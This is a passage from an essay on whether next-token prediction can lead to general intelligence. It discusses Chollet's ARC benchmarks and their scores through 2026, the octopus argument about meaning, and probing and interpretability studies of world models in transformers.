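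Reasoning training may help mostly where developers apply it. In its April 2026 report on the acceleration, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of problem, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

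Someone who argues for a continuous path can count reinforcement learning as one more incremental change, since it adjusts the same parameters in small steps. But the recent trend is no longer evidence for Gwern's original claim that text prediction on a large enough scale will produce general intelligence. Testing that claim would require a series of models that differ only in the size of their pretraining. Epoch's series of models without reasoning training comes closest, but most of them also learned from human ratings, and the series ends with GPT-4.5.

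## Skill and the ability to acquire it: the ARC tests, 2019–2026

Most benchmarks, including those in Epoch's index, measure what a model can do without accounting for what it took to learn it. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objected that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a strong human player is good at learning. We can't infer the same about a strong chess program, because its programmers may have built in what they knew about the game.

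Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He built a test around this definition, and two successors followed. Language models did very badly on each of the three tests at first, but later did well.

### Intelligence as efficiency

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × G)/(P + E)

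G, P and E all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- P, for priors, is the share of that program the system already contains when it starts on the task.
- E, for experience, is the useful new information the system receives while practising, relative to the program's length. If a slow learner needs the same information ten times, it counts each time.
- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that would still be missing if someone had both the system as it started and the shortest program that handles all the practice examples.

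The full formula also weights tasks by their value and allows for training that sometimes fails.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a G of 0.5, and both start with a P of 0.2. If the first needs an E of 0.3 and the second an E of 0.8, the task contributes 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 to the first system's intelligence and 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 to the second's. A pocket calculator gets 0 for addition, however well it adds, because it contains the whole solution from the start and so G is 0. The average success rate that Dhar and colleagues favour would give it the maximum score.

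Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. He offered the measure as a guide for research and didn't claim it was the one true definition. It is a ratio without a threshold, so intelligence in his sense comes in degrees, although he later described his first test as close to all or nothing.

### How an ARC puzzle works

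The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has to apply the rule to it. One of Chollet's examples has a red shape and a blue shape. Someone might solve a puzzle of this type as follows:

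1. In the first pair, the blue shape stays where it is and the red shape moves three cells to the right. "Move red three cells to the right" would explain this.
2. In the second pair, the red shape moves five cells down, so that rule is wrong. But in both pairs the red shape ends up touching the blue one. "Move red towards blue until they touch" explains both.
3. The third pair fits the new rule as well.
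4. The test-taker applies the rule to the new grid and draws the whole result, including its height and width. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but there are three attempts.

The puzzles use no language and no pictures of real things. Solving them requires only knowledge that Chollet considered innate in people, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count to about ten.

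Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet wanted ARC to be a test that nobody could practise for. This matters because the score is the share of puzzles solved and doesn't include prior knowledge (P) or experience (E). It reflects efficiency only if the test-takers start with similar knowledge and little practice.

### Programs in storage

Chollet expected language models to do badly at ARC, for reasons he gives in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He thinks a model learns millions of small text-processing programs during pretraining and stores them in a way that lets it blend neighbouring ones. A prompt works like an address in this store. If someone asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list, the model retrieves information about sorting and a program for changing the style. If no stored program or blend fits the problem, the model can't write a new program.

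He gives the example of ChatGPT, which in the months after its release answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web, and the model gave the answer to that question.

Chollet also claims that neural networks can't learn the exact rule for carrying, because they are smooth curves and carrying is a step-by-step procedure. That is too strong as a general claim about rules, since the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on a form of addition learned a method that worked on new sums. Chollet allows that a curve can imitate a discrete program to some extent. The rest of his account is hard to test unless someone specifies how much a blend of old programs can do before it counts as a new one.

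### From GPT-3 to o3

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public contest on ARC, and the winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up this nonprofit in 2024 to run the contests.

Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), gives GPT-3's score as 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o's as 5% in 2024. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he estimates that pretrained models grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, but that their score on the test rose only to around 10%.

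Systems that could adapt during the test did much better. One entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, presented in December 2024, scored 75.7% at a cost of about $200 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, at over $20,000 per puzzle. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical puzzle.

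Chollet conceded a lot in the statement that Willison quotes, calling the result a "step-function increase" and saying that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He later wrote that o3 was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems one hasn't prepared for.

But he did not concede that scaling had worked. He regards a reasoning model's long chain of thought as a search through possible solutions, a kind of adaptation he had said for years that pretrained models lacked. He added that o3 had used enormous amounts of computing power and still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public puzzles, which the rules permitted.

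His reading is compatible with a continuous path from language models to general intelligence, as with other reasoning models. The result is evidence against the idea that larger pretraining runs alone would be enough, but o3 is still a text predictor with further training.

Chollet's description of the test fits the results less well. He called ARC-AGI-1 essentially binary, meaning that a system without fluid intelligence scores near zero and one with it immediately scores very high. But the 2020 search program scored about 20%, and the 2024 entry that used test-time training scored 53.5%.

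### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

The foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles may require several rules in sequence, or give a symbol a meaning that holds only within that puzzle. Over 400 people tried the puzzles and took about five minutes on average. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that panels of people together solved every puzzle, but that the average individual solved 60%.

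In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, as the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported. Chollet concluded from such results that AI would need something beyond the existing methods of adapting during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model was by then scoring above 90% on both of the first two tests, at negligible cost per puzzle.

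The foundation thinks part of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. Training on the reasoning that led to correct solutions then makes the model better at such puzzles, and the developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles. The secret puzzles would still be new to the model, but it would have seen many similar ones. Developers also had a reason to care about their scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), four leading laboratories published ARC results with their models in 2025.

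As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of plain numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does, so its training data must have included ARC material. However, the model could have learned the colour code from text about the public puzzles, so this doesn't show how much it had been trained on the puzzles themselves or how much that training helped.

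In Chollet's formula, practice before the test raises P, and a higher P means the same score indicates less intelligence. Outsiders don't know P for any of these models, so they can't convert the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% into a rise in intelligence as he defines it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

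The foundation tried to make practice less useful by making the games different from one another. Its designers considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also had a program press keys at random up to a million times, to make sure that luck alone would not complete any level after the first.

The score depends on the number of actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a completed level:

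score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. Later levels count for more.

Because the score squares the ratio of human to model actions, a low score is hard to interpret. A model that completed every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 8%. But the foundation planned to stop models at five times the baseline, and under that limit any completed level earns at least 4%. A model with a total score below 1% must then have failed more than three quarters of the test, by weight.

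People solved every game, as the foundation says, but not every player did so efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The Decoder describes the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while the foundation's September 2026 report uses the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match.

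At release, the best model scored 0.37% by the foundation's figures, and a revision in April gave Claude Opus 4.6 0.50%. Chollet said that month that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%.

### The two results of 3 September 2026

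When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published results for it from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own method for managing long sessions, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between actions, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the record when the session gets too long.

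ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for different settings of how much the model reasons before it acts. They include these, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
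| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used the higher figure, 99.9%, to claim that the model "saturates" the test. Many reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with that harness and Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

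### Whether memory was all that was missing

Memory helped both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, but much of the difference between them came from the models themselves. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% seems to support the add-on view, with memory as the missing part. But when OpenAI tried the same two settings on Sol in July 2026, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, nearly three times as high but still far below Astra's results. The public games don't seem to be harder than the set the foundation uses for its official results, on which Sol scored only 7.8%.

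It is also debatable whether the settings add anything to the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game anew each time from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. People don't forget their plans after every move, so in this respect the Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

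In an earlier experiment with Duke University, the foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness handwritten for the games. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's author knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Like the adding machine attached to a table of sums, the harness supplied one piece of human understanding, which did not help with the other game. OpenAI's memory settings contain no knowledge of any game, so Astra had to find the rules before it could keep them.

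Memory was thus a bottleneck in these games, and relieving it required no new principle. The result doesn't extend to general intelligence as a whole. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### How far the record supports continuity

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
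| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3.0%, o3, May 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Standard harness |

A supporter of continuity can point out that people presented each test as evidence that AI needed new ideas, and that descendants of language models then did well on each one, faster each time. A specific prediction by ARC Prize also failed. It had expected that a model might need substantially more actions than a person even when it completed a game. With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had recruited about 500 members of the public for the comparison, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

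The foundation also noticed that leading models tend to either fail to figure out a game or play it about as efficiently as people once they do. A steadily rising total score can therefore be made up of many sudden jumps on individual games, as in Michaud and colleagues' model of separate skills.

The opposing case begins with how the gains were made. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest models without reasoning training still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release. The team that won the 2025 contest used machine-generated training data and test-time training. Many other entrants used refinement loops, which *ARC Prize 2025* treats as the year's main theme. In one common form, a system proposes a program for a puzzle, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to improve the next attempt. Reinforcement learning gave the reasoning models much of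 their ability. Search and reinforcement learning are old ideas, though, so the gains are evidence against relying on text prediction alone but don't show that anyone had to discover a missing principle.

Other results raise doubts about what the tests measure. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a solver that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% in the contest. Small networks with 7 million parameters and no pretraining have also done well. None of these systems can hold a conversation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class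 of puzzle. The objection is weaker for Astra, which OpenAI built for general use, but only if Astra had not practised heavily on similar games, and its score doesn't show whether it had.

Efficiency in actions is also only part of efficiency in Chollet's sense, which takes prior knowledge (P) into account. Astra learned each game from fewer moves than people did, but it started with far more training data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Some of the human players will have played video games, so they had prior knowledge too. If all of a model's training counts towards P, people are probably still far more efficient. But Chollet's formula counts only the knowledge relevant to a particular game, and nobody has measured how Astra and people differ in that.

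The foundation also replaces each test when models master it, and openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. The series will keep producing tests on which current models do badly, so a near-zero score at launch is weak evidence that something fundamental is missing, just as mastering one test is weak evidence that nothing is missing elsewhere. The results of 2024 to 2026 do rule out the strong claim that systems built on language models can't work out an unfamiliar rule during a test, but they leave open how far that ability extends beyond small grids.

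### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet has changed his mind about what AI systems can do, but much less about pretraining. He accepts that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, but the summary of a talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The paper *ARC-AGI-3*, which names him as the benchmark's designer, argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model already knows enough about it and a program can check the answers exactly. It argues that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in this way. It also says that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce innovations on the scale of a new paradigm are "well outside our reach".

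Astra's results came five months after that version of the paper. In its report on them, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone and a noticeable step up in what leading models can do. The foundation says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that future tests may cover open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems.

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says the missing ingredient is program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a set of examples. He points out that a network trained to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten, whereas a few lines of code can sort a list of any length. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so he wants neural networks to guide the search. The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, is working on a system that saves useful pieces of programs in a growing library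 and reuses them. Chollet is therefore among the researchers who expect to close the gap by combining known types of components.

Astra's behaviour in the games partly supports Chollet. It kept notes in its own code-like shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When the foundation ran it in another harness that let it execute code, it wrote programs for each game, including a maze solver to which it added separate programs for combat and the patrols. Astra was therefore assembling new programs on the spot, as Chollet had said an intelligent system must. But Astra is a descendant of the language models he had said could not write such programs, and it wrote them without a separate program-synthesis engine.

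## Whether text can carry understanding, 2020–2026

GPT-6 Astra could work out the ARC games by pressing keys and checking what changed, but during pretraining a network has only text and no contact with the things the text is about. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that such a network can't learn what words mean, however much text it gets. If they are right, Gwern's step from prediction to understanding fails.

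### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers want to convey with them:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pair (e, i) if someone can use e to convey i. For example, "Open the window" can convey a wish about an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Text supplies only e, so learning from it is like having to fill in the right column of a two-column table when given only the left.

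They illustrate this with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it serves mainly to keep A company.
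4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A finds this a sensible answer.
5. A bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, because it can't connect the words with sticks or bears.

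Unlike Searle in his Chinese room argument, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text will eventually respond to an unfamiliar request in a way that shows it doesn't understand.

Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2 and got five useless replies, one of which was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

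In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together pieces of their training text according to probability, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper concerned other problems, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in web text, but the phrase became popular. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions it alongside "autocomplete on steroids" as a common way of dismissing early models.

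The phrase combines two claims, that a network has no connection to the things its words refer to and that it only recombines old text. The first could be true even if the second is false. For example, a program that adds by carrying digits has no connection to apples or anything else people count, but it gives correct answers to sums nobody has written down before.

### What the argument got wrong

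The prediction about arithmetic failed before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, was trained only on text and could add two-digit numbers.

Current chatbots also give usable advice about bears. They are a less clean test, because developers train them on people's ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn only from text. But the octopus was at an unfair disadvantage, because it had heard only two people's small talk, while a language model's training text includes survival guides.

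Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text makes no difference. People always find new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. They overlook the possibility that the octopus might find a rule that works for new messages, as the column rule for addition works for new sums.

Public Java code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. In a concession that turned out to matter, Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to recognise these tests would have some access to what the programs mean. Arithmetic text is similar, since "3 + 5 = 8" gives both an expression and its value. In such fields, text contains part of the information about meaning that it otherwise lacks.

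None of this refutes their definition of meaning, because the definition doesn't depend on performance. They discussed programs that learn to translate by training on separate texts in two languages, without any matched sentences. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. No success at a text task could therefore show that a text-only system understands. Someone who defines general intelligence by problem solving can accept that and still expect the system to solve the problems.

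The paper also points out that children don't learn language from exposure alone. Infants learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from brief play with a speaker, but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about children, but much weaker evidence about a learner that reads more text than any person could in a lifetime.

### Meaning from relations, and text with causes

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition itself in 2022. They argued that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. We know what a unicorn is without having seen one, and someone blind from birth can know a great deal about colour. If they are right, text can convey much of what words mean, because the way people use words reflects how their concepts are related.

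The names of the compass points illustrate how much relations alone can determine. There are 24 ways to match four names to four directions. Knowing that north is opposite south and east is opposite west leaves 8 of them. Knowing also that east is a quarter turn clockwise from north leaves 4, and no further statement about the relations among the four can reduce that number. But pointing in one direction and naming it fixes all four names.

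In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could link colour names to numerical colour codes. They gave it examples of names paired with codes, then asked it to name the colours for other codes. GPT-3 could often name colours that were not in the examples. It also did fairly well when the researchers rotated the whole colour space, so that it could not rely on recalling the usual codes. Text had apparently taught it much about how colours relate to one another, and the examples allowed it to connect those relations to the codes.

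Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that relations are not enough, and that an internal state has to be connected to a thing in order to be about it. They thought language models could have such connections because the world causes much of what people write. People usually write that a bridge is closed because it is closed, and the text then shapes the model's internal states. Causation alone is not enough, since tree rings also depend on rainfall without being about it. They therefore also required that a state has been kept because it carried information about the world. Training on human ratings can meet this condition if raters reward true answers. They thought pretraining alone could meet it only in limited cases, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

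On their account, the octopus lacked feedback more than it lacked eyes. It never learned which of its replies had helped A.

Piantadosi and Hill pointed out that researchers can't determine conceptual roles from a model's training task and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

### Othello-GPT

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to study closely on games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li's team wrote each game as a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in the data marked which squares were neighbours.

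After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The researchers also removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate on games that began with that move was still only 0.02%, so the network was not looking up games it had memorised.

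Probes tested whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a given square was empty, black or white. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activity for each option and picks the option with the highest sum. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong, but about 26% on an untrained network.

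Neel Nanda found in 2023 that linear probes could read the board almost perfectly when they were trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black from white. Finding legal moves requires that distinction, whichever colour is playing. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the right colour in all four cases.

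A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from any complete record of the moves, even in a network that ignored the board. To test whether the network relies on a representation, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

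Li and his colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. In 1,000 trials, they compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On ordinary positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can produce, where memorised games would not help. Nanda got the same effect by adding a single pattern of numbers to the network's activity.

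This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can build a world model, an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes. But the game is a tiny world, and its moves describe it completely. Bender and Koller could also reply that the network has learned the game's structure without learning what it refers to, since nothing connects the network's internal board to actual discs.

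The network doesn't seem to compute its board very elegantly either. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues found many neurons that apply narrow rules, each for a particular square in a particular arrangement, but little sign of a general procedure for flipping discs. These rules are more compact than a table of games, but so many special cases don't much resemble the column rule.

### Routes without a map

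Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a very different result in 2024, when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes to the destination, so by the usual measures they had learned the map.

Vafa's team then checked whether the predictions were consistent with any map. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a driver with the same destination has the same choices after either one. A network with a map should therefore accept the same continuations after both. The networks trained on shortest routes did so in only about 10% of cases, yet a probe could identify the current intersection from their activity about 90% of the time.

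The researchers also drew the map that the predictions implied. It contained streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

The training data seems to have been part of the problem. Networks trained on random walks through the city did much better on the tests of consistency, and coped better with closed streets, than networks trained on shortest routes. Shortest routes include no wrong turns, so a network trained only on them has no examples of what follows one. Vafa's team found the same contrast in Othello. Of two networks that Li had trained, the one trained on random games passed their tests and the one trained on championship games mostly failed them, although both usually predicted legal moves.

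Human text is probably closer to purposeful driving than to random walks, because people choose what to write about. This gives some reason to expect that world models learned from text will have gaps on subjects people rarely write about.

### Orbits without gravitation

In 2025 Vafa and three colleagues turned to planets. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new systems with great accuracy. They wanted to know whether it had found the law behind them:

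F = G m₁m₂/r²

F is the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the network a little further to output forces, then had a program search for the simplest formula that fitted the network's outputs. If the network had been using Newton's law, this small amount of extra training should have been enough for the search to recover it. Instead, the search produced a meaningless formula, which changed when the researchers used different samples of solar systems.

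The researchers also gave o3 and two other large language models some of the forces and asked for the rest. Those answers didn't follow Newton's law either, even though such models can state it on request.

Kepler, too, described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. A single planet moves in an ellipse, and anyone who fits an ellipse to its past positions can predict its next position without knowing about forces. So the experiment contradicts Gwern's claim that reaching a low enough loss requires understanding, at least when, as here, a shallower description predicts the data equally well.

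Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in early 2026 that transformers can find the law after a few general changes to their training. With a long record of past positions, their network fitted ellipses. When they let it use only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the forces. But they knew which law they hoped it would find, just as Lake and Baroni knew which ability they wanted their exercises to train.

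### Multi-step inference in Claude

Othello and taxi networks are far simpler than a chatbot. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others as the model produced an answer. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe features as patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to one concept.

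When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which then led to Austin. When Lindsey's team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was making the inference and recalling a familiar association at the same time.

When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words appeared before it began the second line. One line ended in "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed the feature for that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model outputs one token at a time but can prepare for a token several words ahead. The researchers estimated that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

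### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. For each layer, they calculated a matrix J that gives the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, at the same position or any later one, over 1,000 texts. To read a state, they multiply h by J and pass the result through the model's own output stage:

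lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce at some point.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" high on its list, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the components for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

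Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of its depth, so the model apparently identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the "spider" component already contained some of the "8". Similarly, for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

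The researchers also tested whether different processes can use the same component. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, possibly because the lens can't capture how the model represents small numbers.

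Their clearest demonstration of the difference between decoding and reliance used passages in Spanish. They replaced the internal "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a question about the passage:

| Task | Can the lens read "Spanish"? | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Answers French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
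| Continue the passage | Yes | Continues in fluent Spanish |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Still detects it |

Decoding alone would have given the same result for all four tasks, but the intervention showed that the model relied on this representation for only two. It must have used other information about the language for the other two.

This distinction also matters for a result Keller and Eisenmann draw on. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on the activity in a middle layer of a small Llama model, and it could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann infer that a model that gives a wrong answer may already have determined the right one. That may be so, but a probe can't establish it without an intervention.

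When Gurnee and colleagues fully suppressed the most active of these components, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Critics who warn against taking fluent text as a sign of understanding can cite this result, since the model stayed largely fluent even as its reasoning suffered. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model only stitches text together, because then it would have no separate reasoning to lose.

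Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares some components of a language model to the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The paper's example is planning a shopping trip, which we can describe and control, while the brain adjusts our posture unnoticed. The researchers don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

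The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's study of its own models. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on the workspace theory, mention in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that Anthropic was still revising its report during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

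### The dispute in 2026

In early 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They answer yes. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth across fields and enough depth within them, and that it has no sharp boundary. They describe three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. Johnson reports that they think the best language models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third.

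They compare this with how we infer other people's intelligence from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Under Chollet's definition, however, the faster learner is more intelligent.

Their answer on world models sets a low standard. In a passage that a reader quotes in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen in different circumstances. (Yann LeCun uses the term for something more demanding, a component that predicts the results of possible actions for use in planning.) The taxi networks would still have trouble meeting this standard, because many of their routes fail when a few streets close. The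 orbit network would do better, since it could predict orbits in solar systems it had never seen, even though it had not learned the law that governs them.

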